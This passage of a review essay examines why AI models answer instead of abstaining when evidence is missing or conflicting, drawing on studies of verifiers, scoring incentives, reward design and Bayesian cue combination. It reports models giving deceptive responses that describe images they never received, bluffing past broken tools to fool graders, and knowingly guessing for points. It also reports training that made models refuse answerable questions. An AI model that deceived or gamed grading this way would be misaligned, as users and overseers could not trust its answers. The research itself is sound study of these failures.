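Madhusudhan and colleagues also paired a "reasoner" that proposes an answer with a "verifier" that looks for flaws in it. In the one-pass version, the verifier either approves the answer or replaces it with "I Don't Know". In the other version, it can send the answer back with feedback for up to three rounds, and the system abstains if the two still disagree. The table gives results under the ordinary prompt.

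| | Accuracy: model alone | Accuracy: one pass | Accuracy: up to three rounds | Recall: model alone | Recall: one pass | Recall: up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMMU problems** | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 38.2% | 39.3% | 1.2% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 | 68.3% | 53.6% | 59.1% | 4.9% | 61.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 50.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 4.0% | 56.2% | 70.0% |
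| **Documents** | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% | 46.2% | 46.1% | 17.0% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | 55.8% | 60.1% | 2.0% | 69.4% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 58.2% | 45.0% | 50.1% | 3.6% | 64.4% | 58.6% |

Both designs greatly increased abstention, but they also reduced accuracy on intact questions. Sonnet's accuracy on documents fell by 21 points in the one-pass version, which suggests that the verifier rejected almost a third of the right answers. That system abstained on about 42% of the intact document questions, as calculated from the published rates.

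With each system's most favorable prompt, Sonnet and GPT-5 had slightly higher Matthews coefficients on documents with one pass (0.383 and 0.321) than with up to three rounds (0.367 and 0.303). Both models also scored higher with one pass on MMMU. Qwen scored higher on documents with up to three rounds (0.200, against 0.171 with one pass) and about zero on MMMU with both designs. On documents, all three models scored higher alone, with a suitable prompt, than in either design.

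Madhusudhan and colleagues base part of their case for miscalibration on this comparison. But the two designs also have different rules for abstaining. In the one-pass version, the verifier is prompted to abstain as soon as it finds essential evidence missing. In the longer version, it is prompted to request a revision until the final round, even if no revision could supply the missing page. The reasoner therefore gets more chances to write an answer that the verifier will approve.

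This could explain why GPT-5's recall on documents was 69.4% with one pass but only 48.9% with up to three rounds. Its accuracy on intact questions was higher with more rounds, so the extra rounds may have led it to give both good and bad answers that it would otherwise have withheld. Extra rounds also favored answering in DeclineCraft, where letting a model request up to two more searches significantly reduced correct abstention in 30 of 40 setups but barely changed average accuracy.

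More rounds also don't necessarily mean deeper reasoning, because the same model may repeat its mistakes. Dai and colleagues tried several ways to improve performance on the eight-card problems. Gemma-3-12B chose the valid combination 14% of the time when it answered directly and 30.5% when it reviewed its answer. When it had to copy out the cards, choose a combination and then check it against every rule, it succeeded only 10.5% of the time. But when an ordinary program took the model's copy of the cards and tried every combination, the success rate rose to 89.5%. This worked only if the copy was good enough. The smaller Gemma-3-4B often left out cards, and its success rate fell from 10.25% to 0.5%.

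The search for contradictory memos also shows that more computation is not enough, since the method of checking mattered more than the amount. A system that made repeated calls to GPT-5.6-sol found the exact set 92% of the time at $7.23 per attempt. The file-based software that succeeded every time cost $0.58, while OpenCode, another file-based system, succeeded only 10% of the time.

MM-AQA's comparison is therefore good evidence that extra rounds of its procedure don't help much, but weak evidence about whether deeper reasoning would. A fairer test would let the verifier abstain in every round, vary only how much it reasons, and report results for contradictory notes separately.

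## The view that training rewards answering

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes express doubts and then answer anyway. One explanation is that training has rewarded answers but not admissions of ignorance. On this view, models abstain mainly where developers have trained them to, and that training may have covered missing evidence better than conflicting evidence.

### The scoring argument

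*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues first explain why models produce wrong answers at all. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, including facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It could still reply "I don't know", so they need a further argument to explain why it guesses.

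That argument starts from the benchmarks developers use to compare and improve their models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower under its rubric than an answer with made-up details.

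Under this scoring, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and an abstention earns none. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains, and developers who optimize for the score will end up with the model that guesses.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute. It is less certain that benchmark scores have so much influence on training, because developers can reward things that public benchmarks don't measure. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives here and don't test the link. They do point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, so this stage of training might also cause some of the miscalibration that others blame for the pattern. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and a reward strengthens the behavior that led to success.)

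Their remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the instructions. The tester sets a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the cost as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with *t* in place of 1 − *d*.

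The table applies three scoring rules to the faulty annual reports, using invented probabilities, and shows the average score for answering. Abstaining always scores zero.

| | Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.25 (error costs ⅓) | *t* = 0.75 (error costs 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page missing, figure guessed from trend | 5% | 0.05 | −0.27 | −2.80 |
| Table and note equally credible | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
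| Table trusted nine to one | 90% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

With no penalty for errors, the model should answer in all three cases, so the scoring argument alone predicts too many answers everywhere and no difference between missing and contradictory evidence. With a mild penalty, the model should abstain when the page is missing and answer when the sources conflict, which is the pattern in MM-AQA. Kalai and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it suggests that a mild penalty could produce the asymmetry without special training on missing pages.

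None of these rules gives extra credit for pointing out a problem with the evidence. A model that answers $4.2 million and mentions the conflicting note scores the same as one that gives only the figure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are incomplete.

*Seeking in Space* (2026) gives an example of a model guessing for points. Models explored a space and then answered questions about the objects in it. In 37.4% of its attempts, Anthropic's Claude Opus noted that it had never seen an object and answered anyway. In one case it wrote that the table was "never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". Declining an answerable question earned nothing, and Opus got the highest exploration score without declining any unanswerable questions.

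GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84.1% of the unanswerable questions in the same test. The difference between it and Opus makes it unlikely that strong models inevitably guess. The test's total score rewarded guessing, but that doesn't show that Opus learned to guess from similar scoring in training.

### What changed with GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's training and safety tests, has the most direct evidence from a commercial developer. OpenAI found that its earlier reasoning models made things up when a tool failed or an image was missing. It gives an explanation similar to the scoring argument, that a model can learn to be overconfident during reinforcement learning because a bluff that fools the grader earns a high reward.

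OpenAI therefore gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks that needed network access or hardware the model didn't have. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or made them return error codes. It also removed important content from users' requests, such as the image a question was about.

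The table compares the result with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. In the missing-image test, for example, a model might describe a chart it never received.

| | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses: chart questions with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive responses: web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
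| Deceptive responses: coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Abstention recall on AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The largest improvement was on a test that closely resembles one of the training tasks. Recall rose by only nine points on the much broader AbstentionBench.

The training tasks that OpenAI lists include missing inputs and broken tools but no contradictory sources. If that list is typical, models have had much more practice at reporting a missing image than at reporting two figures that disagree, which would produce the asymmetry. This is an inference that OpenAI doesn't make, and these tests don't include conflicting sources. OpenAI also says the tasks cover a few settings where the problem had been especially severe, so GPT-5 may have had other relevant training.

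Other results weaken the inference. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways, so the new tasks may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-5 also seems to have learned only a narrow lesson from them. Asadi and colleagues found that it still described images that nobody had attached. Under MM-AQA's ordinary prompt, it answered almost every document question whose evidence had been removed. A general habit of reporting gaps should have prevented many of those answers. The tax study also found the asymmetry in models from several other companies, and OpenAI's training tasks don't show how those companies trained theirs.

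OpenAI's results for two smaller models show more clearly how much willingness to answer can vary. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on about 1%. The small reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on about half. A benchmark that counted only right answers would still rank o4-mini higher, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

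### Changing the reward

Researchers can isolate the effect of the reward by training copies of the same model with different rewards. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They first rewarded only right answers, although every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 8% of human-written unanswerable word problems, down from 30%.

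They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. With this training, the same model's recall was 85%. Accuracy on solvable problems was up to seven points lower than with the standard training, depending on the test. Recall reached 99% on unanswerable factual questions, though the model had trained only on mathematics.

The 99% is hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues didn't test factual questions that have answers. A model that had learned to abstain on everything outside mathematics would have done just as well. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the training problems and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable, so the training may sometimes have rewarded abstaining on a solvable problem.

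*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) compared two rewards for answering factual questions. The first gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The second gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents.

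| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstention scored as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention scored as zero | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the first reward, the second halved the number of wrong answers at a cost of 3.7 points in right ones.

Abstention almost disappeared under the first reward because training could weaken it but never strengthen it. The model responds to the same question several times, and training strengthens the responses that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score −1 and the model learns nothing. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions score below average, and training weakens them. Under the second reward, training strengthens abstentions in groups that have wrong answers but no right ones.

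Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining. This raised abstention to 33.7% but lowered the share of right answers to 50.5% (calculated from the published scores). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across several models and datasets.

False abstention was much more common when the model was trained to imitate examples. Wei and colleagues trained another copy of the model on examples that gave the correct answer to questions it could answer and "I don't know" to the rest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions, that copy abstained on 91.3% of problems and solved only 2.4%, while the copy trained with a reward of zero for abstaining abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

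A larger penalty for errors should make a model require more confidence before it answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets this penalty at λ, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). It suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model would need 99% confidence to answer. The rule is the same as Kalai and colleagues', with λ in place of *t*/(1 − *t*), except that each value of λ needs its own trained model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) comes closer to Kalai and colleagues' proposal because its method can adjust a model's confidence target without an external decision system.

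In practice, the size of the penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, point out a problem with GRPO, the training method that Wei and colleagues used. GRPO measures how far each score is from its group's average, then divides by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose a group has three abstentions, which score 0, and three wrong answers. With a penalty of 0.1 per error, the average is −0.05 and every score is 0.05 away from it. With a penalty of 10, the average is −5 and every score is 5 away. Dividing by the spread gives abstentions +1 and wrong answers −1 in both cases.

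In such groups, a small penalty therefore pushes the model towards abstention as strongly as a large one. With a penalty of 0.1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 9% confident. But within 50 training steps of GRPO, the model abstained on between 61% and 79% of answerable questions. Yang and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the division.

### Training models that take images

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude from MM-AQA that vision-language models need training that takes abstention into account. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of training on three open models, using 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. Training the models to imitate example responses raised their abstention rates from 14–35% to 88–95%, with no instruction to abstain in the prompt.

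None of the trained models declined to describe an image, and their accuracy on MMMU hardly changed, so they had not learned to decline everything. But describing an image is an easy test, and the study has no control with images that are damaged but still readable. One model also combined refusal language with an attempted answer in 31% of its responses. Suresh and colleagues don't count these as clean abstentions, though some might help a user as a flagged answer would.

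When the defect is less obvious, rewarding the final response may not be enough to teach a model to decline. *HumblePRM* (2026) tested models on 931 questions about ambiguous images and counted only responses in which the model declined and cited insufficient visual evidence. The rate was 48.7% for the original model, 48.3% after training that rewarded only the outcome, and 61.6% after training that rewarded individual reasoning steps. The proposed explanation is that an outcome reward can't distinguish a model that misread the image from one that noticed the ambiguity and answered anyway.

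### Training on conflicting evidence

Most of this training concerns questions that lack information or exceed what the model knows. For example, the unanswerable problems in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) all have missing premises. Shi and colleagues included some problems with impossible conditions, such as a polynomial whose requirements are no longer compatible. These are close to contradictions, but the study doesn't report their results separately.

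Researchers who work on conflicting evidence often want the model to answer. *ERA* (2026) gives extra training weight to cases where a model's memory conflicts with a reliable retrieved text, and in those cases the model should typically follow the text. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs the model not to abstain merely because documents disagree. A model that learned from such examples would reconcile conflicting sources because its developers wanted it to.

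Yang and colleagues trained models on both missing and conflicting evidence. Their models searched 21 million Wikipedia passages for answers to questions that require several facts. To create a conflict, the researchers added up to eight paraphrased copies of a false claim and left the original passage in place, and the right response was the answer in that passage. To simulate missing evidence, they hid the passages that gave the answer, and the right response was to abstain.

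The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B before this training, with a reward for right answers only, and with their full method.

| | Before | Right answers only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overturned by eight false copies | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Accuracy with eight false copies | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Abstained when evidence was missing | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |

Training that rewarded only right answers nearly eliminated abstention when evidence was missing but had a much smaller effect when the evidence conflicted. The model already followed the false claim in most conflicts before this training, though earlier training by its developer could have contributed.

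The false copies worked mainly by filling the top search results, so the original passage often never reached the model. Across three versions of the model, eight false copies overturned 25% to 34% of right answers when the model had found the original, and 70% to 85% when it had not. Much of the failure was in the search, so the study is less relevant to cases where the model has both conflicting passages.

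The full method did not solve false abstention. The trained model abstained on 27.8% of questions when the evidence was intact, only ten percentage points less than when it was missing. A Llama model with the same training distinguished the two cases better, abstaining on 25.0% of questions with intact evidence and 52.5% with missing evidence. Some abstentions on intact evidence may have been reasonable, because the model often failed to find the passage it needed.

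*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards a search model more for abstaining on questions it is unlikely to get right. When Yang and colleagues tested the resulting model under its usual prompt, it never abstained when evidence was missing, so rewarding abstention in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another.

The reward was also not enough to teach Qwen2.5-7B to resist the false claims. Yang and colleagues first had the model imitate searches that continued past the false claims to the original passage. Without those examples, the eight copies still overturned 69.4% of the right answers given by a model trained with a penalty for errors.

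A puzzle experiment suggests why the examples mattered. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny language models on games in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice.

When the games a model first learned from showed this switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, reinforcement learning usually taught the model to make it. In one setup, 9 of 10 runs succeeded. When the games showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs succeeded, and training made the switch even rarer. The model almost never tried the hammer at the right moment, so it almost never earned the reward for doing so. With four to eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs succeeded at the 1-in-232 level.

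The same thing could happen with contradictions. In the tax study, GPT-5 mini often abstained when a fact was missing but hardly ever when facts conflicted. If a developer rewarded such a model equally for abstaining in both cases, it would often be rewarded when facts were missing but almost never when they conflicted. Training could then widen the existing gap. This is speculative, because the largest of the puzzle models had only 85 million parameters. A developer might also avoid the problem by starting with worked examples, as Yang and colleagues did.

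## The view that reconciling is sound inference from imperfect sources

A fourth view holds that answering from conflicting evidence is often the right response, whereas the first three explanations mostly treat it as a failure. Scanners misread digits, authors forget to update footnotes, and captions end up under the wrong pictures. Someone who gave up at every discrepancy would learn little from real documents, so a good reasoner weighs the sources and answers if one is clearly more credible.

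Suppose the sales table in an annual report is right 99% of the time, a note at the end is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The table gives $4.2 million and the note gives $3.6 million. There was a 9.9% chance that the table would be right and the note wrong (0.99 × 0.10), a 0.9% chance of the reverse, and a 0.1% chance that both would be wrong. The disagreement rules out the possibility that both are right, so the probability that the table is right is 9.9/10.9, or about 91%. The conflict lowers the reader's confidence in the table from 99% to 91%, which is still enough to answer under Chow's rule if the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error.

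If the report contained neither the table nor the note, the same reader could only guess and would abstain. Careful weighing can therefore produce the pattern in MM-AQA. Al Nazi and colleagues' human annotators behaved similarly, almost always answering if one of three sources still supported a listed answer.

This view doesn't justify every answer, since a careful reader would still abstain if the table and the note were equally reliable. A model that weighs its sources soundly should be less confident when they conflict, and its answer should depend on which source is more reliable.

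### Cue combination in human perception

Psychologists have studied this kind of weighing in people, who sometimes get conflicting information from their senses. They call each piece of sensory information a cue. In early experiments, one sense often seemed to dominate. When people held a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look rectangular, the shape they perceived depended almost entirely on sight. But when people judged how rough a surface was, touch counted about as much as sight.

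Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, explained both results with one principle, that people weight each sense by its reliability. They asked people to judge the height of a virtual ridge, about 55 mm, by sight, touch or both. People saw the ridge on a screen and felt it through motorized devices on the thumb and index finger, so the researchers could make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. They could also make the picture less reliable by adding visual noise.

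Ernst and Banks first measured how much people's estimates varied when they used only one sense. They then predicted the estimate from both senses together:

combined height = *w* × seen height + (1 − *w*) × felt height

*w* = (1/σ²ₛ) / (1/σ²ₛ + 1/σ²ₜ)

Here σ²ₛ and σ²ₜ are the variances of the estimates from sight and touch, respectively. If the variances are equal, each sense has a weight of 0.5, and a ridge that looks 58 mm high but feels 52 mm high should seem 55 mm high. If the variance for touch is four times that for sight, sight has a weight of 0.8, and the ridge should seem 56.8 mm high.

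People's judgments closely matched these predictions. Sight dominated when the picture was clear, and touch dominated when it was very noisy. The noise changed at random between trials, so people must have adjusted the weights during the one second that each ridge appeared. Reconciling the two senses also made people more precise, as their combined estimates varied less than their estimates from either sense alone.

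Averaging works for heights because both senses measure the same ridge with small errors. It doesn't work for two sales figures if one is a typo, because the average, $3.9 million, is then wrong whichever source is right. When choosing between separate answers, a reasoner should instead add up the support for each.

### "Blind faith in text"

Research on vision-language models also began with reports that one source dominates. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models questions about images, along with short texts that supported a wrong answer. For cases where a model's answer from the text alone differed from its answer from the image alone, they measured how often it followed the text when it had both. On everyday photographs, the rate ranged from 9.6% for Claude Sonnet to 85.5% for the open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose accuracy fell from 79% to 29%. The researchers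 called this "blind faith in text" and suggested that it arises because models train on far more text than images.

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) found the opposite in some models. When asked to report what a caption said, models such as InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often reported what the conflicting image showed instead.

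Uncertainty about each source may explain part of this disagreement. Deng and colleagues found that models tended to follow the source they were more certain about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tested this more systematically with six open models and questions about colored shapes. They made images harder by shrinking or partly hiding the shape, and texts harder by replacing a statement like "the square is blue" with one saying that the square is the same color as a morpho butterfly's wings. As a model became less certain about the text relative to the image, it followed the text less often.

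The models also had stable preferences. Some Qwen models followed the image even when they were more certain about the text, while the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards the text. But these results don't show whether a model switches to the source it is more certain about or adds up the support from both.

### A rule for conflicting text and images

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) tested these possibilities on 2,765 conflicts between an image and a short passage. In one, the image shows a clear blue sky, the passage describes it as overcast and gray, and the question is what color the sky is. Of the questions, 1,000 were about scanned documents, 1,000 about everyday photographs and 765 about real-world scenes such as streets. The passages for the documents and photographs came from Deng and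 colleagues' test.

The researchers blurred each image at five levels and replaced between 20% and 100% of the words in each passage with random ones. Including the undamaged versions, this gave 36 combinations for every question. They tested four small open models from 2025 and 2026.

They measured a model's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

log-odds = log [*P*(passage's answer) / *P*(image's answer)]

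Log-odds of zero mean that the two answers are equally likely. At +3, the passage's answer is about 20 times as likely as the image's, a probability of 95%, and at −3 the reverse is true. Barua and colleagues measured the log-odds four times for each item, with different material in the prompt each time.

| Material in the prompt | What the log-odds measure |
|---|---|
| Question only | Prior |
| Question and passage | Text evidence + prior |
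| Question and image | Image evidence + prior |
| Question, passage and image | Preference |

The prior is how strongly the model favors one answer before it has any evidence. Subtracting it from the log-odds with the passage leaves the text evidence, which is usually positive. The same subtraction with the image leaves the image evidence, which is usually negative. The rule then predicts the preference when the model has both sources:

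preference = *w*ₜ × text evidence + *w*ᵥ × image evidence + prior

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior odds by how much more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The text and the image have separate terms because the rule assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, errors in one source are unrelated to errors in the other. (This would fail if, for example, someone had copied the passage from the image and misread it.)

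A reasoner that followed Bayes' theorem exactly under this assumption would have both weights equal to 1. Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from data for each model and each set of questions, because a model might consistently overweight or underweight one kind of evidence.

### How well the rule predicts models' choices

The researchers estimated the weights from versions in which at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict the models' preferences on new questions with both sources damaged. The table compares their rule with four alternatives by R², the share of the variation in preferences that a rule accounts for.

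| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add both, with weights of 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| **Add both, with estimated weights** | **0.85** | **0.80** | **0.69** | **0.86** |
| Also let each source change the other's weight | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Also estimate a weight for the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

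A rule that follows the more confident source predicted the models' preferences much less well, so the models seem to blend their sources. Extra terms barely improved the predictions. Larger versions of three of the models gave similar results, with R² between 0.76 and 0.87. The fit was weakest for the Gemma models.

The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages so that they stayed fluent but gave less and less support for their answer. In one series, the first passage said the brand name Rossignol was clearly visible on a pair of skis, the next mentioned only partial lettering, and the last left out the brand. The weights estimated from blur and random words predicted preferences almost as well as newly estimated ones, with R² within 0.021 for every model. The weights therefore seem to be fairly stable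 for a given model and type of question.

The rule gives a different explanation of blind faith in text. On undamaged items, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence, for every model and set of questions. This is unsurprising, because the passage states its answer but the model has to interpret the image. A model can therefore follow the text most of the time without giving it extra weight.

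Qwen3.5-4B even gave text evidence less weight than image evidence. On the real-world scenes, its text evidence averaged +4.77 and its image evidence −1.65. Its weights were 0.477 for text and 0.707 for images, and its average prior was −0.10. A question with exactly these values would have a predicted preference of

0.477 × 4.77 − 0.707 × 1.65 − 0.10 ≈ 1.0

which is a 73% chance of choosing the passage's answer. On documents, where the two kinds of evidence were closer in strength, the same model leaned towards the image. The image-leaning models in other studies could be following the same rule with different weights or evidence. Barua and colleagues didn't test LLaVA-NeXT or InstructBLIP, however, so this is still a hypothesis for those models.

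The explanation also doesn't show that the models were right to rely on the text. "Text evidence" here measures how far a passage shifts the model's answer when it has no image. A model that accepted every passage as true would have very strong text evidence but could still have an ordinary weight for text, because the evidence term would already include the effect of that uncritical acceptance.

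### The balance and the weight of evidence

The rule has an odd consequence when one source is damaged. The invented values below use a weight of 1 for both sources and a prior of zero.

| | Text evidence | Image evidence | Sum | Probability of the passage's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources clear | +4 | −4 | 0 | 50% |
| Image blurred | +4 | −1 | +3 | 95% |
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

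Blurring the image raises the probability of the passage's answer from 50% to 95%, even though the passage hasn't changed. A model that answers only above 80% confidence would abstain when the image is clear and answer when it is blurred. This is reasonable if the model has no other way to judge the sources, because a blurred image is a weaker reason to doubt the passage. But if the image was right, the blur leads the model to give a confident wrong answer where it would otherwise have abstained. Barua and colleagues found a shift of this kind on documents, where even the mildest blur moved Qwen3.5-4B's average preference from the image's answer to the passage's.

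The sum is also zero when there is no evidence, so it can't distinguish ignorance from an even conflict. The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed a similar problem in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He separated the balance of evidence, meaning how far the favorable evidence outweighs the unfavorable, from its *weight*, meaning the total amount of relevant evidence (a different sense from the weights in the rule). New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

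Keynes compared drawing a ball from two urns, one known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls and the other holding them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one-half in both cases, but there is more evidence for that figure when the proportions are known. Similarly, the clear conflict and the lack of evidence in the table have the same balance. Adding the sizes of the evidence without their signs gives a rough measure of weight, which is 8 for the conflict and 0 for no evidence. Keynes thought that weights could be compared only in some cases.

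He was also unsure whether weight had much practical significance. He considered using it to decide whether to look for more information. He argued that looking further is often best when knowledge is slight and can be increased, but he found no clear principle for when to stop.

Ignorance and conflict give the same result partly because the rule compares only two answers. Suppose instead that there are 20 possible answers, each with a probability of 5% before any evidence. If the passage and the image support different answers, and each makes its answer about 55 times as likely as any of the other 18 (the +4 and −4 in the table), those two answers have a probability of 43% each. A model that answers only when its confidence is above 25% would then answer when the sources conflict and abstain when it has no evidence.

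This is the fourth view's best explanation of the original pattern, but it assumes the model has no strong prior. If the question alone makes one answer seem likely, the model may answer confidently without evidence. Gemma3-4B's priors were often strong, with a standard deviation between 3.7 and 6.1 in log-odds. Strong priors could also contribute to the mirages that Asadi and colleagues found, in which models described images that nobody had attached.

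### Abstaining and keeping sources apart

Barua and colleagues measured which of two answers a model found more likely. This produces a preference for every item, even if the model would have declined to answer if allowed. They also let the models reason and then choose between the two answers in a multiple-choice test. When a model's choice didn't depend on the order of the options, it matched the measured preference 75% to 82% of the time. This test also forced a choice between the two answers, so the study can't show when a model would abstain. Adding an option such as "the sources conflict" would test whether models choose it when strong evidence on each side cancels out.

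Deng and colleagues didn't force models to choose between two answers. When a model was uncertain about both the text and the image, its response often matched neither source's answer. Some of those responses may have been abstentions, which the researchers did not count separately.

People also judge whether two cues have the same cause, which the fitted rule leaves out. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because the puppet's mouth moves in time with the speech. The illusion would weaken if the puppet were on the other side of the room. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) studied a simple version of this illusion in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*. Nineteen people saw a flash and heard a tone at the same time, each from one of five positions, and reported where each had come from.

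The researchers compared their reports with a mathematical model that first calculates *p*, the probability that the flash and the tone have a common cause. It then estimates the position of the tone:

position = *p* × (estimate from both cues) + (1 − *p*) × (estimate from sound alone)

As the cues move further apart, *p* falls and the flash has less influence on where the tone seems to be. Suppose the tone seems to come from straight ahead and the flash from 10° to the right. People located flashes much more precisely than tones, so weighting by reliability alone would put the tone at about 9.5°. If *p* is 0.3, this model puts it at only about 2.9°. (Both figures leave out a small adjustment for people's tendency to expect things straight ahead.)

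This model accounted for 97% of the variation in people's responses, while one that always combined the cues accounted for 56%. In another experiment, people reported a common cause less often as the distance between the flash and the sound grew. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* describes the same gradual shift from combining cues to separating them in later research on humans and other primates. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, used brain imaging to trace this process through successive stages. Early areas represented sight and sound separately, a later area combined them, and only the last stage took account of whether they shared a cause.

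Ernst and Banks anticipated this limit. The seen and felt heights in their experiment never differed by more than 11%, and they suggested that people might discount one sense if the gap were larger.

A similar judgment matters for documents, because combining two figures into one answer is a mistake if they describe different things. The fitted rule has no step for this judgment, because its weights stay the same however much the two answers differ.

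Barua and colleagues' results are weak evidence that the models lacked such a step too. They trained a flexible statistical method to predict preferences from the same measurements of evidence and prior. It could have learned, for example, that a model discounts both sources when they strongly disagree, but it raised R² by at most 0.015. The test was limited because every item contained a conflict and the researchers didn't vary how far apart the answers were.

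### Whether the weighing is sound

Barua and colleagues say they are not claiming that the models behave optimally. They estimated the weights from the models' behavior, and theory doesn't predict those values. The weights fitted to individual questions ranged from 0.43 to 0.93, so every model counted each source for less in combination than alone. Many weights were closer to 1 when fitted to averages, which suggests that noise in the individual measurements explains part of the shortfall.

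Their test also can't show whether weighing the sources made the models more accurate, because it didn't treat either answer as correct. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) used quantities with known values. Nine models estimated the ratio between two lines, the position of a marker, or the distance between the ends of a path through a maze. They worked from text, an image or both.

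In the line task, many of the models gave less weight to images that were blurred, as a sound reasoner should. When given both sources, Llama-4 Maverick did better than an average of its separate estimates weighted by reliability according to Ernst and Banks's formula. GPT-5 mini was much less efficient. In the maze task, its estimates from text were almost perfect, but it still gave too much weight to its poorer estimates from images. A model can therefore be accurate with one source and still combine two sources poorly.

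Models also respond to features that have little to do with reliability, such as the order of the sources. Deng and colleagues found that Phi3.5 followed the text more often when the text came before the image. In the study of conflicting health pages, the order of the two pages changed some answers.

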